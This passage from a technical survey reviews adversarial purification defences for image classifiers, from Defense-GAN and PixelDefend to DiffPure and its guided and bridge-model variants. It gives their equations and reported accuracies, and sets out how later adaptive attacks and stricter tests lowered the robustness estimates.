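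The two errors must be smaller on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST for the defence to help. An l-infinity change of 0.3 on a digit can have an l2 length of up to 8.4, so a reconstruction that misses the clean digit by 2 or 3 may still be much closer to it than the attacked image was. The usual CIFAR-10 attack of 8/255 has an l2 length of at most 1.74, so a reconstruction error of 2 would distort the photograph more than the attack did. The generator would also have to reproduce animals and vehicles against varied backgrounds, which is much harder than reproducing digits. Athalye and colleagues note that Defense-GAN had not been shown to work on CIFAR-10 and tested it on MNIST instead.

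Samangouei and colleagues warn that a poorly trained GAN lowers accuracy on both clean and attacked images, and that L and R may be hard to choose without knowing the attack. They also tested larger images, 64 by 64 photographs of faces that the classifier sorted by gender. Defense-GAN kept 90–93% accuracy under FGSM and a randomised version of it, and 75–82% under the C&W attack. However, centred faces have much the same layout, so they are easier for a generator to model than the ten classes of CIFAR-10.

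### The results and re-test of Defense-GAN

In the black-box tests, the attacker trained a substitute network on 150 real images and additional synthetic ones, labelled by the target classifier. FGSM with ε = 0.3 on the substitute reduced the accuracy of four MNIST classifiers to between 21% and 81%, depending on the pairing of classifier and substitute. Defense-GAN restored accuracy to 89–93%. On Fashion-MNIST it raised accuracy from 21–51% to 42–61%, but adversarial training against the same attack did better in six of the eight pairings. An ε of 0.3 is nearly ten times the usual CIFAR-10 limit, and Samangouei and colleagues found that it made clothing hard for even people to recognise. With ε = 0.1, a classifier trained on reconstructions reached 88.44% accuracy on Fashion-MNIST.

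Accuracy was much higher under white-box attacks than under black-box attacks, which should have been a warning. One of the Fashion-MNIST classifiers was 87.9% accurate under white-box FGSM but 58.6% and 47.9% accurate under the two black-box attacks of the same size. An attacker who knows the whole defence can also run the black-box attacks, so true white-box accuracy cannot exceed the lowest of these figures. All four classifiers showed the same pattern on both datasets. Athalye and colleagues list this pattern among the signs that a defence obstructs the attacker's gradients instead of removing adversarial examples.

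The C&W attack gave another such sign. It had no limit on the l2 size of the change, and a large enough change can turn any image into an image of something else, so a working attack should reduce accuracy to zero. But Defense-GAN kept 91.6% to 98.9% accuracy on MNIST. To compute its gradients, the attack had to work backward through every step of the search for z, and Samangouei and colleagues presented this difficulty as an advantage. They also reported that accuracy under white-box FGSM fell from 98.8% to 94.7% when L fell from 200 to 25, and concluded that a longer search makes the defence more robust. Another possible explanation is that 25 steps give poor reconstructions, since a different classifier in the table above lost about that much accuracy on clean digits.

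Athalye and colleagues avoided the search altogether by looking for adversarial examples directly in the generator's range. They solved

minimise ‖G(z) − x‖² + c · ℓ(G(z)) over z,

where ℓ is a loss that falls as the classifier moves away from the true label and c is a weight. Because the attack changes z itself, it differentiates through the generator once per step and never through the defence's search. With 50,000 steps, which took less than a minute per image, it succeeded on every image. The changes were about 1.5 times as large as those needed to fool the classifier without any defence.

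These images would completely defeat a perfect projection, but the attack failed against the real Defense-GAN because the defence's approximate search returned a slightly different image. Defense-GAN's remaining robustness therefore comes partly from the inaccuracy of its search, and a more accurate search would bring it closer to the perfect projection that the attack defeats.

Athalye and colleagues then attacked the real procedure with BPDA, using the identity function as the substitute. This reduced accuracy to 55% with perturbations of l2 norm up to about 4. The earlier FGSM attack had seemed to leave accuracy at nearly 99%, even though it allowed perturbations up to twice as large. Ilyas and co-workers had independently developed almost the same defence, found the same weakness in it, and added adversarial training to strengthen it. Athalye and colleagues did not test that version.

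### PixelDefend

PixelDefend uses PixelCNN, a model that writes the probability of an image as a product over its values, taken row by row from the top left:

p(X) = Π p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁).

For each value, the model gives a probability to each of the 256 possible levels, given the values before it. A GAN offers no such probabilities, so Defense-GAN can measure only distance, while PixelDefend can look for a more probable image close to the input. It aims to solve

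maximise p(X*) over X*, subject to ‖X* − X‖ ≤ ε_defend in the l-infinity norm.

Song and colleagues first tried a standard gradient-based optimiser, but it usually made the image less probable. They settled on a greedy method that goes through the values in order and replaces each with the most probable level within ε_defend of its input value, given the values already purified. Suppose an attack has raised a value from 120 to 128 and ε_defend is 16. The method considers the levels from 112 to 144. If the purified pixels above and to the left make 121 the most probable level, the method almost restores the original value. If they make 140 the most probable, it moves the value further from the original, and the error affects the predictions for later pixels.

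The motivation came from an experiment by Song and colleagues, who trained PixelCNN only on clean images and then tested it on CIFAR-10 images with adversarial changes of up to 8/255. The model assigned systematically lower probabilities to the attacked images than to clean ones. Random noise of the same size also lowered the probabilities, but it reduced their classifier's accuracy only from 92% to 87%. Low probability is therefore not what makes a change adversarial, and the experiment does not rule out attacks that keep the probability high.

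Choosing ε_defend involves a trade-off similar to choosing L in Defense-GAN. A small value may leave the attack in place, and a large one lets the purified image drift toward the image that is most probable under the model. Song and colleagues set it to 16 on CIFAR-10 and 32 on Fashion-MNIST. They also tried an adaptive version, meant to leave already probable images unchanged, but chose its threshold using knowledge of the possible attacks.

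On CIFAR-10, PixelDefend lowered clean accuracy from 92% to 85% and raised accuracy under the strongest of the tested attacks from 0% to 46%, with a perturbation limit of 8/255. Combining the adaptive version of PixelDefend with FGSM adversarial training raised accuracy under attack to 70%, compared with 32% for the best earlier defence tested. On Fashion-MNIST, PixelDefend lowered clean accuracy from 93% to 88% and raised accuracy under the strongest attack from 0% to 83% at the same limit.

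These attacks targeted the classifier alone. Song and colleagues also tried to attack the whole procedure by differentiating through all the pixel updates, but the gradients vanished and the attack returned the original images. It took about ten hours to produce 100 images, none of which fooled the defence. They argued that such an attack would also be difficult because gradient methods work poorly on PixelCNN and because the classifier and the generative model have independent weights. They promised to publish their code and invited others to attack it.

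BPDA never differentiates through the purifier, so it avoids both the vanishing gradients and the difficulty of optimising PixelCNN's probabilities. The identity function is a particularly good substitute for the purifier here, because purification can change each value by at most 16 levels. Using a later version of PixelCNN, Athalye and colleagues reduced accuracy from the claimed 46% to 9%. They also found that adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained classifier did not make it more robust.

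### Energy-based purification

An energy-based model assigns each image an energy U(x), which is low for likely images:

p(x) = exp(−U(x)) / Z.

The constant Z makes the probabilities sum to one and is impossible to compute in practice, but the gradient of U does not involve it. Hill and colleagues purify an image by repeating the update

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ − (τ²/2) ∇U(xₖ) + τ·noise,

with fresh standard Gaussian noise at every step, a procedure called Langevin sampling. The gradient pulls the image toward lower energy while the noise disturbs it. They set τ to 0.01 and took 1,500 steps. Without the pull, the noise would build up to a standard deviation of about 0.39 per pixel value, twelve times the attacker's limit of 8/255.

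If the run is long enough, the result no longer depends on the starting image, which removes any adversarial change but also the object in the picture. Long before that, the image tends to stay among pictures of the same kind for many steps, so Hill and colleagues look for a run long enough to remove the attack but short enough to keep the class. In their experiments, 100 steps or fewer gave almost no robustness, and the benefit levelled off at around 2,000 steps.

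Long-run purification with an energy-based model requires images that still look realistic at the end of the run. Earlier energy-based models usually produced oversaturated images. Hill and colleagues reduced the problem by training first with Adam, a fast optimisation method, and then with plain gradient descent at a low learning rate. When they used Adam throughout, clean accuracy after long runs was poor and the defence failed.

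Because each run gives a different result, the defence averages the classifier's output over 150 runs for every prediction. Averaging also makes testing fairer. With about ten runs, some images received the wrong label by chance, which a tester could have mistaken for a successful attack.

The base classifier had 95.30% clean accuracy and no robustness. With purification, it had 84.12% clean accuracy and 78.91% accuracy on PGD examples transferred from the base classifier. An adaptive attack with BPDA and EOT reduced accuracy to 54.90%. The attack averaged over 15 runs at each of 50 steps and restarted five times. Evaluating the 10,000 test images once took about two and a half days on four graphics processors.

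Hill and colleagues were more careful than most designers of test-time defences, but their 54.90% robust accuracy depends on treating 1,500 noisy steps as the identity function when computing gradients. Croce and colleagues warn that this approximation can be weak for procedures with many iterations. Exact gradients would require second derivatives, as with CODIP, but through 1,500 steps instead of thirty, and might be too unstable to use. The true robust accuracy could therefore be well below 54.90%, but these experiments don't show how far below.

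### Score-based purification

Yoon and colleagues wanted to avoid runs of more than 1,000 steps. They trained a network to output the score directly. The score is the gradient of the log-probability, ∇ log p(x), which for an energy-based model equals −∇U(x). The training method, denoising score matching, adds Gaussian noise of size σ to a clean image x and asks the network s to point back from the noisy image x̃:

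minimise the average of ‖x̃ + σ² s(x̃) − x‖².

The network thus learns to remove noise, which is closer to the purifier's task than learning an energy and hoping that its gradient is accurate. To purify an image x′, the method first adds noise and then follows the score:

x₀ = x′ + noise, xₜ = xₜ₋₁ + αₜ₋₁ s(xₜ₋₁).

The updates after the first step are deterministic. Before each update, the method takes a tiny trial step and sets the step size α based on how quickly the score shrinks. It takes about ten steps, repeats the procedure from ten different noise draws, and averages the classifier's probabilities.

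The added noise has a standard deviation of 0.25 per pixel value, eight times the attacker's limit. Yoon and colleagues argue that the noise masks the adversarial change and makes the input resemble the noisy images the network was trained on. The defence lowers clean accuracy from 95.80% to 93.09% with noise of 0.1 and to 86.14% with noise of 0.25.

Without added noise, the method kept 76.87% accuracy under BPDA but only 47.6% under SPSA, a black-box attack that estimates gradients by comparing the loss at pairs of nearby images. As with Defense-GAN, the attack that used less information lowered accuracy more, so BPDA was not finding the most damaging changes to the images. With noise of 0.25, accuracy under SPSA rose to 80.80%, which Yoon and colleagues took as evidence that the noise had fixed the weakness. But the noise also disturbs SPSA's loss comparisons, so part of the rise may come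 from a weaker attack. The lowest accuracy with noise was 69.71%, under 100 steps of BPDA with each gradient averaged over 15 noise draws.

Croce and colleagues saw that this defence could be attacked without approximating gradients, because purification consists of ordinary forward passes through the score network, which standard software can differentiate. They ran ten steps of APGD through the whole defence, averaging each gradient over 200 noise draws, and measured 33.7% accuracy on 1,000 images. A longer attack might reduce this further. The original attack and the re-test used similar numbers of gradients per image (1,500 and 2,000), although each gradient in the re-test took more computation. The main difference was probably the accuracy of the gradients.

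Yoon and colleagues also presented a certificate, a guarantee that does not depend on any attack. They treated the purifier and classifier together as a randomised smoothing classifier, for which the predicted label cannot change within an l2 radius of

R = (σ/2) [ Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) ].

Here p_A and p_B are the probabilities of the two most likely labels under noise, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25, p_A = 99% and p_B = 1%, the radius is about 0.58, a third of the maximum length of an l-infinity change of 8/255. A certificate with this radius therefore does not cover the attacks that reduced accuracy to 33.7%. The published estimates are also approximate, since they use only 100 images and 100 noise draws per image.

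*PurSAMERE* (2026) criticises the update rule itself. Following the score leads to points where it is zero, but these may include saddle points rather than probability peaks, or places where an imperfect network wrongly outputs zero. *PurSAMERE* instead searches locally for an image with low expected reconstruction error.

### GANs in later purification work

*Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* (2025) traces the field from GANs through energy-based and score-based models to diffusion models. *MANI-Pure* (2025) attributes the decline of GANs to the limited quality of their reconstructions and their weakness under adaptive attacks. The first reason fits the evidence better. Adaptive attacks also removed most of PixelDefend's robustness and half of the robustness reported for the score-based method, so this weakness was not unique to GANs. The score-based method, however,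 kept 86% clean accuracy on purified CIFAR-10 images, and DiffPure later used a similar sequence of adding and then removing noise.

Researchers still use GAN training in purifiers, but for related problems and in a different role. *PUREVQ-GAN* (2025) cleans poisoned training images, which an attacker has altered so that a classifier learns the wrong thing. *RemedyGS* (2025) repairs images designed to make 3D Gaussian splatting, a technique for building 3D scenes from photographs, use excessive computation. Both train a network to output the cleaned image directly, instead of searching a generator's codes as Defense-GAN did, and use a GAN's second network during training to keep the output from blurring. Without that second network, *PUREVQ-GAN* still defended strongly against poisoning, but the blurred images lowered the classifier's accuracy.

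## Purification with diffusion models

A diffusion model learns from a forward process that adds a little Gaussian noise to an image at each of about 1,000 steps, until only noise remains. A network learns to predict the noise in an image at any step. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and repeatedly subtracts part of the predicted noise. For purification, this denoising can start partway, from a noisy copy of the input.

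The score-based purifier of Yoon and colleagues came close to using a complete diffusion model, and Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) used one in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*. Researchers have since tested the resulting method, DiffPure, more than any other purifier, and estimates of its robustness have fallen several times.

### How DiffPure works

DiffPure first adds noise to the input image xₐ, whether or not someone has attacked it:

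x(t*) = √α(t*) · xₐ + √(1 − α(t*)) · ε.

Here ε is standard Gaussian noise, and t* is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far the forward process runs. The factor α(t) falls from 1 at t = 0 to almost 0 at t = 1. Under the usual noise schedule α(0.1) is about 0.90, so at t* = 0.1 the defence shrinks the pixel values by 5% and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.32. Diffusion models normally rescale pixel values to between −1 and 1, so the attacker's limit of 8/255 becomes 0.063, about a fifth of the noise's standard deviation.

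The reverse process then removes the noise. If the full process has 1,000 steps, t* = 0.1 corresponds to 100 of them. In the common discrete form, DDPM, each reverse step computes

xₜ₋₁ = [ xₜ − (βₜ / √(1 − αₜ)) · ε̂(xₜ, t) ] / √(1 − βₜ) + σₜ · z,

where ε̂ is the network's prediction of the noise, βₜ is the small variance that forward step t adds, αₜ is the value of α at that step, and z is fresh Gaussian noise. The base classifier labels the final image. Because DiffPure draws random numbers in both directions, two runs on the same image give different results. Another sampler, DDIM, leaves out the fresh noise in the reverse process.

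DiffPure's main attraction, which it shares with earlier purifiers, is that it needs no retraining of the classifier and assumes no particular attack. The diffusion model trains on ordinary images, and only the choice of t* depends on the expected size of the change. Nie and colleagues tested this on a CIFAR-10 classifier with three attacks, including StAdv, which shifts pixels slightly instead of changing their values:

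| Defence | Clean | l-infinity, 8/255 | l2, 1.0 | StAdv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, l-infinity | 86.8% | 49.0% | 19.2% | 4.8% |
| Adversarial training, l2 | 85.0% | 39.5% | 47.8% | 7.8% |
| PAT | 82.4% | 30.2% | 34.9% | 46.4% |
| DiffPure | 88.2% | 70.0% | 70.9% | 55.0% |

DiffPure beat each adversarially trained classifier even on the attack used in its training. Later re-tests make the size of these margins doubtful.

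### What the noise argument proves

Nie and colleagues support the method with a theorem. Let p be the distribution of clean images and q the distribution of attacked ones, and let pₜ and qₜ be the same distributions after the forward process has run to time t. Then the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them never grows:

∂KL(pₜ ‖ qₜ)/∂t ≤ 0,

with equality only when the two distributions are already the same. They conclude that increasing noise washes out the adversarial change. Since the reverse process and the classifier treat both sets of noisy images in the same way, they cannot make the two sets easier to tell apart again.

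The theorem does not guarantee the correct label for any single image. Even if the two distributions matched exactly, the classifier could label attacked cats as dogs and attacked dogs as cats, as long as the overall mix stayed the same. The theorem also holds for any two sets of images, so the noise makes the distributions of cat and dog pictures more similar too. The defence works only if the attack disappears before the object does, and the theorem does not compare how quickly each disappears.

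At t* = 0.1, the noisy copies of a clean image and of its attacked version follow two Gaussian distributions with the same spread, with centres √α · ‖δ‖ apart. If the attack changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by the full limit of 8/255, the l2 norm ‖δ‖ is about 3.5 on the rescaled pixels. The centres are then about ten standard deviations apart, so the distributions hardly overlap. The noise hides the change in any one pixel but not the change across the whole image, so whether the attack survives depends on the reverse process.

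A second theorem concerns the choice of t*. With high probability, the distance between the purified image and the clean original is at most

‖δ‖ + √(e^(2γ) − 1) · C + γ · C′,

where γ grows with t*, and C and C′ are constants. Nie and colleagues use this to argue that t* must stay small, or the image will lose its content. The bound is smallest at t* = 0, where it equals the length of the attack, so it cannot show that purification brings an image closer to the original. For CIFAR-10 at t* = 0.1, the middle term alone is more than 26, against an attack of at most 3.5.

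"Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification" chose t* by experiment. Clean accuracy fell steadily as t* grew, while robust accuracy rose to a peak and then fell. The paper used 0.1 against l-infinity attacks on CIFAR-10, 0.075 against smaller l2 attacks, and 0.15 on ImageNet. For large photographs of faces, attacked at 16/255, it used 0.4 and 0.5.

### The original results

The main tests used AutoAttack on 512 images, with each gradient averaged over 20 random draws. The rivals in this table are the strongest adversarially trained classifiers of the same design that Nie and colleagues list, leaving out those trained on extra data:

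| Dataset and classifier | Limit | DiffPure, clean | DiffPure, robust | Rival, clean | Rival, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | l-infinity, 8/255 | 89.02% | 70.64% | 87.50% | 65.24% |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | l2, 0.5 | 91.03% | 78.58% | 91.79% | 78.32% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | l-infinity, 4/255 | 67.79% | 40.93% | 64.02% | 37.89% |
| ImageNet, WRN-50-2 | l-infinity, 4/255 | 71.16% | 44.39% | 68.46% | 39.25% |
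| ImageNet, DeiT-S | l-infinity, 4/255 | 73.63% | 43.18% | 66.50% | 35.50% |

Attacking the whole procedure is difficult because ordinary differentiation stores the intermediate results of every reverse step and runs out of memory. Nie and colleagues instead used the adjoint method, which computes the gradient by solving a second differential equation from the purified image back to the noisy one. The method recomputes the intermediate images along the way, so its memory use does not grow with the number of steps.

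This was a more serious test than most earlier purifiers had received. Under BPDA with EOT, the usual test at the time, DiffPure kept 81.40% accuracy on CIFAR-10, about 11 points more than under the adjoint attack. DiffPure was also compared with GAN-based purifiers on the face photographs, though only under BPDA. Accuracy at identifying whether the person wears glasses was 90.63% with DiffPure, 10.80% with a purifier that searched a GAN's codes, much as Defense-GAN does, and 75.00% with one that used an encoder network to find the code.

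Nie and colleagues also ran an experiment that looks more important in hindsight, replacing the random reverse process with a deterministic one that uses the same network. Clean accuracy rose slightly, from 89.02% to 90.79%, but accuracy under attack fell from 70.64% to 39.86%. They saw this as evidence that randomness makes the defence stronger, but it could equally mean that randomness made their attack weaker.

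### Lee and Kim's re-evaluation

The adjoint method gives the exact gradient in theory, but in practice a numerical solver follows the equation in finite steps, and its errors can send the attack in the wrong direction. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, therefore differentiated through the reverse steps directly. When this needed too much memory, they used a "surrogate process" that removes the same total noise in fewer, larger steps. A graphics card with 40 gigabytes of memory could handle at most 20 of these steps. They used the surrogate process only to compute gradients, and tested the resulting images on the full defence.

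They also compared AutoAttack with plain PGD, run for 200 steps with each gradient averaged over 20 draws. These are the results for DiffPure on CIFAR-10 with the WRN-28-10 classifier:

| How the attack gets its gradients | Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Identity function in place of the purifier (BPDA) | BPDA with EOT | 81.45% |
| Adjoint method | PGD with EOT | 74.38% |
| Surrogate process | AutoAttack | 63.60% |
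| Surrogate process | PGD with EOT | 46.84% |

Better gradients lowered accuracy under PGD by 27.5 points. This left it almost 17 points below accuracy under AutoAttack, although most researchers would have expected AutoAttack to be the stronger attack because it contains improved versions of PGD. A likely reason is that AutoAttack stops at the first success. When the defence is random, one unlucky draw can end the attack on an image that would be classified correctly on the next draw.

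By these figures, DiffPure was no longer ahead of adversarial training. A classifier of the same design, trained adversarially without extra data, kept 63.38% accuracy under AutoAttack and 66.01% under PGD. On ImageNet the two approaches were about equal, at 38.71% for DiffPure and 39.11% for the best adversarially trained ResNet-50 in the comparison. The same method reduced the accuracy of the score-based purifier of Yoon and colleagues to 33.48%, in line with the earlier re-test by Croce and colleagues.

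Lee and Kim found that DiffPure made adversarially trained classifiers less robust, contrary to what Nie and colleagues had reported. One such classifier had 69.03% accuracy under PGD on its own, 58.24% with purification at t* = 0.1 and 52.97% at t* = 0.2.

Lee and Kim then found that purifying an image several times in a row raised robust accuracy but lowered clean accuracy, and that the best results came from adding less noise in the early rounds. Their schedule for CIFAR-10 has eight rounds: four with 30 forward steps, two with 50 and two with 125. It averages the classifier's output over ten such runs. Accuracy under PGD with EOT rose from 46.84% to 55.82%, with clean accuracy unchanged at about 90%. On ImageNet, a similar schedule raised accuracy under the same attack from 38.71% to 42.15%.

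The nine points recovered on CIFAR-10 are less certain than the loss that preceded them. One run takes 470 reverse steps, and ten runs take 4,700, so the attack had to rely on a much shorter surrogate. In Lee and Kim's own experiments, when the defence used three or five rounds, attacks that differentiated through only two or three did more damage than attacks that differentiated through all of them. This suggests that gradients through a long chain of rounds guide an attack poorly. A better attack might therefore remove part of the gain.

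Li and co-workers soon confirmed Lee and Kim's estimate for DiffPure in *ADBM* (2024). They avoided both the adjoint method and the surrogate by discarding intermediate results and recomputing them when needed, which takes longer but gives the full gradient. They measured 45.83%, one point below the estimate, so the surrogate had been a good approximation for DiffPure.

Stronger attacks also changed estimates of how much noise is best. Lee and Kim found that robust accuracy rose until about t* = 0.2, twice the value that Nie and colleagues had used. In *ADBM*, robust accuracy rose with every increase tested, while clean accuracy fell. In *DiffAttack* (2023), Kang and co-workers attacked the intermediate images of the reverse process as well as the final label, and found that a moderate amount of noise worked best. The best t* thus depends on the attack and the sampler, so a defender cannot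 choose it by testing against a weak attack.

### One random draw or repeated tries

EOT assumes that one change to the image can defeat most of the defence's random draws, so averaging their gradients leads toward that change. *DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, NeurIPS 2024) argues that this assumption often fails for diffusion models. Some draws share a weakness, while others each have a different one. Gradients from these other draws point in conflicting directions and can cancel the gradients from the draws that share a weakness.

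At each step, their attack takes ten draws and uses each draw's loss and the gradient at its purified image to estimate which draws a single change could defeat together. It then gives those draws more weight when it updates the attack. To save time, it adds up the ten weighted gradients at the purified images and sends only the sum back through one representative run of the purifier. This replaces ten long gradient computations with one, but lowers the attack's effectiveness by about 1 to 4 points.

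They also changed how accuracy is counted. A random defence may label an image correctly on one try and wrongly on the next, so an attacker who needs only one success, for example at a login, can keep submitting the same image. Suppose each image has a 90% chance of a correct label on each draw, independently of the other draws. The accuracy on one draw is 90%, but only 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of the images are labelled correctly on all ten draws. If instead 90% of the images are always labelled correctly and the rest never are, both figures are 90%, so a test with one draw per image cannot distinguish the two cases.

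Wang and colleagues therefore report two numbers, the average accuracy over ten draws and the share of images that get the correct label on all ten. These are the results for DiffPure with a WRN-70-16 classifier on CIFAR-10, at 8/255:

| Attack | Average of ten draws | Correct on all ten |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.98% | 76.56% |
| BPDA with EOT | 70.74% | 36.72% |
| AutoAttack with DiffAttack's loss | 57.60% | 33.79% |
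| PGD with EOT | 52.73% | 31.05% |
| DiffHammer | 42.54% | 22.66% |

DiffHammer lowers average accuracy ten points further than PGD does and usually gets close to its best result within 10 to 30 steps. On ImageNette, an easy ten-class subset of ImageNet, it lowered DiffPure's average accuracy at 4/255 to 38.36%, while PGD lowered it to 54.30%.

Without any attack (first row), ten tries produce at least one error on 23% of the images, because the noise sometimes destroys the object. The last column therefore reflects ordinary unreliability as well as weakness to attack. A defender can reduce this unreliability by averaging over many runs, as Hill and colleagues did. When Lee and Kim averaged over 40 runs at t* = 0.2, clean accuracy rose by about 8 points and accuracy under attack stayed about the same, but each prediction took 40 times as much computation.

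The right count depends on the threat model. The average applies to an attacker who gets one try, such as someone submitting a photograph that a system will process once. The stricter count applies where the attacker can retry unnoticed, but it falls as the number of tries grows, so it has no fixed value.

Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, likewise attribute DiffPure's apparent strength to inaccurate gradients and to tests that use a single purification. They also argue theoretically that an attack on the whole procedure mainly targets the diffusion model, not the classifier, by steering the reverse process so that its output is adversarial instead of natural. In the conference version, they conclude that the defence "collapses" once a test accounts for randomness and repeated submissions.

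### Fixing the random numbers

*Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (Yuezhang and Wei, 2025) instead removed the randomness from the test by giving the attacker the exact random numbers that the defence would use. With those numbers fixed, the purifier is a deterministic function, so an attack can follow its gradient without averaging over random draws.

| Dataset and attack | Clean, random numbers fixed | Attacked, random | Attacked, random, with EOT | Attacked, fixed |
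|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity 8/255, PGD | 85.8% | 71.9% | 59.3% | 23.7% |
| ImageNet, l-infinity 4/255, BPDA | 68.5% | 63.7% | 59.0% | 29.5% |

They explain the contrast by treating EOT as a transfer attack. It optimises the image against an average over many purifiers, but only one of them then purifies it. To measure the mismatch, they compared each attack's change to the image with the best change found for the known draw. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.17 for EOT. It was only 0.08 between changes fitted to two different draws.

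Yuezhang and Wei attribute the lost robustness to gradient masking, meaning that the randomness kept the attacker from finding the right direction. This explanation is probably too strong. In the white-box setting of Athalye and colleagues, the attacker cannot predict the random numbers and has to find one change that works on most draws. Some images may have a weakness on each draw but no single change that works on most of them. For those images, the randomness gives real protection against a single try. Accuracy with fixed random numbers measures purification without this protection, and true accuracy against an attacker who doesn't know the draw can only be higher.

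The 23.7% may still overestimate accuracy in the fixed case. This study's PGD attack with EOT left 59.3% accuracy, while Lee and Kim's left 46.84% on what seems to be a similar defence, so this study's attacks may have been comparatively weak. Yuezhang and Wei also cite a similar test by Liu and co-workers, which left 16.8%. The ImageNet figure was obtained with BPDA, and an attack using direct gradients could lower it further.

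### Compression instead of restoration

Yuezhang and Wei found that DiffPure moves attacked images further from their clean originals, contrary to the usual explanation that it moves them closer. On CIFAR-10, the average l2 distance from the original rose from 1.08 before purification to 3.64 after it. The purified images also scored lower on a standard measure of visual similarity to the originals. As a group, purified images did become statistically more like clean ones, as expected from the theorem of Nie and colleagues, but this likeness did not correlate with robustness across different purifiers.

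Most of the added distance comes from the random numbers. When Yuezhang and Wei ran the purifier repeatedly on one image, the results spread over a radius of about 3.3. When they fixed the random numbers and purified many slightly different versions of the image from within a radius of about 1.0, the results lay within 0.24 of their centre. For a given set of random numbers, the purifier moves the image and its attacked version to almost the same point. Robustness then depends on whether the classifier labels that point correctly and whether the purifier shrinks the attack enough.

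They measure the shrinkage with a compression rate,

CR = ‖f(x + η) − f(x)‖ / ‖η‖,

where f is the purifier with fixed random numbers and η is a small random change. A rate of 0.2 means that the change comes out at a fifth of its original length. In the table, "reverse only" means running the reverse process without first adding the forward noise, and all accuracies are for CIFAR-10 with known random numbers:

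| Sampler | Steps | Compression rate | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM | 20 | 0.420 | 1.0% |
| DDPM | 50 | 0.299 | 8.6% |
| DDPM | 100 | 0.231 | 23.7% |
| DDPM | 150 | 0.201 | 35.3% |
| Reverse only | 100 | 0.195 | 34.9% |
| Reverse only | 150 | 0.177 | 43.0% |
| DDIM | 100 | 0.281 | 10.9% |

Robustness rises steeply as the rate falls below about 0.3, and the three samplers lie on nearly the same curve. The curve follows from how well the base classifier withstands smaller changes. If purification shrinks an attack of 8/255 to a fifth of its size, the classifier faces a change of about 1.6/255, and a tester can measure directly what share of images withstand a change of that size. This method predicted robustness of 26.0% for DDPM at 100 steps, against a measured 23.7%. It overestimated the reverse-only version by more, predicting 40.9% against a measured 34.9%, perhaps because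 an attacker can choose directions that shrink less than random ones.

The reverse-only results are hard to reconcile with the original argument for DiffPure. If forward noise removed the effect of the attack, omitting the noise should weaken the defence. But when the random numbers were known, the version without forward noise was more robust at both 100 and 150 steps.

Compression occurs because the score points back toward likely images from all sides. If images follow a Gaussian distribution, one step of size h along the score shrinks a change by the factor 1 − h/σ² in a direction where images have variance σ². With h = 0.008, a change in a direction of variance 0.01 shrinks to a fifth of its length, while one in a direction of variance 1 keeps 99% of its length. The purifier therefore removes changes that look unlike natural variation and leaves realistic ones nearly intact. An attacker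 who can find a realistic change within the limit gains an advantage similar to that of Athalye and colleagues, who searched within Defense-GAN's range.

### Guided and bridge-model purification

Stronger noise removes more of the attack but also more of the object. Guidance tries to ease this conflict by adding a term to each reverse step that pulls the image in a useful direction. An early version, GDMP, pulls it toward the input so that the object stays recognisable. Under attack, the input contains the adversarial change, and the guidance pulls that back in too. Lee and Kim measured the effect on CIFAR-10 with two ways of comparing images, the mean squared difference and SSIM, an index of visual structure:

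| Guidance | Clean | BPDA | PGD with EOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.70% | 75.23% | 38.44% |
| Mean squared difference | 89.96% | 75.59% | 24.06% |
| SSIM | 93.75% | 74.02% | 6.88% |

Using SSIM removes most of the defence's robustness, but the robustness measured with BPDA hardly changes. Anyone who relied on BPDA would have chosen SSIM for its better clean accuracy.

Lin, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, use a robust classifier as the guide. Their method, AGDM, draws each new image around a shifted centre:

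μ + sΣ · ∇[ log p(y | xₜ) − D(g(x′), g(xₜ)) ].

Here μ and Σ are the centre and spread that the diffusion model predicts, s sets the strength of the guidance, g is the guide's output and x′ is the input. The first term makes the image a more convincing example of label y. The second keeps the guide's output for the image close to its output for x′, so AGDM compares the two images by these outputs instead of by their pixels. The true label is unknown at test time, so y has to be predicted.

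The guide learns to classify clean images correctly and to respond in the same way to each clean image and its attacked version. This is a form of adversarial training. It takes less computation than training the diffusion model on attacks, because training doesn't run the reverse process.

AGDM combines features of both families of defence. It returns one purified image, as DiffPure does, but it also follows a robust classifier's gradient toward a label, as CODIP does. Unlike CODIP, it uses only one label, so if the attack fools the guide, the first term pulls the image toward the wrong class. AGDM leaves the base classifier unchanged, but it loses part of DiffPure's main advantage because training the guide requires choosing an attack.

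The results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, all with a WRN-28-10 classifier, are the highest here for purification under PGD with EOT:

| Defence | PGD, with EOT for purifiers | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, no extra data | 66.01% | 63.38% |
| DiffPure | 46.84% | 63.60% |
| Lee and Kim's schedule | 55.82% | 70.47% |
| AGDM | 64.06% | 78.12% |

AGDM's clean accuracy was about 90%. With the larger WRN-70-16, its robust accuracy was 66.41% under PGD with EOT. On ImageNet at 4/255, its robust accuracy was 45.90%, compared with 42.15% for Lee and Kim's schedule. It also did better than DiffPure against StAdv, at 59.4% compared with 55.0%, even though that attack is not bounded by a norm.

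Lin and colleagues point out that a defence should be judged by its worst result, and by that measure AGDM's 64.06% narrowly beats the 63.38% in the first row. But their tables also include newer classifiers, trained adversarially with additional synthetic images, that keep up to 71.07% accuracy under AutoAttack. AGDM's guide is itself a robust classifier, so measuring the guide's accuracy under attack without diffusion would show how much of the 64% comes from purification.

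Bridge models change how the diffusion model is trained instead of steering it at test time. An ordinary diffusion model learns to recover clean images from noisy versions of them, but under attack the purifier receives noisy versions of attacked images. *ADBM* trains the model to map these noisy attacked images to their clean originals, so its training matches the task. As with AGDM, this makes the defence depend on the attacks used in training. Li and co-workers built the strong full-gradient attack described earlier to test the method properly.

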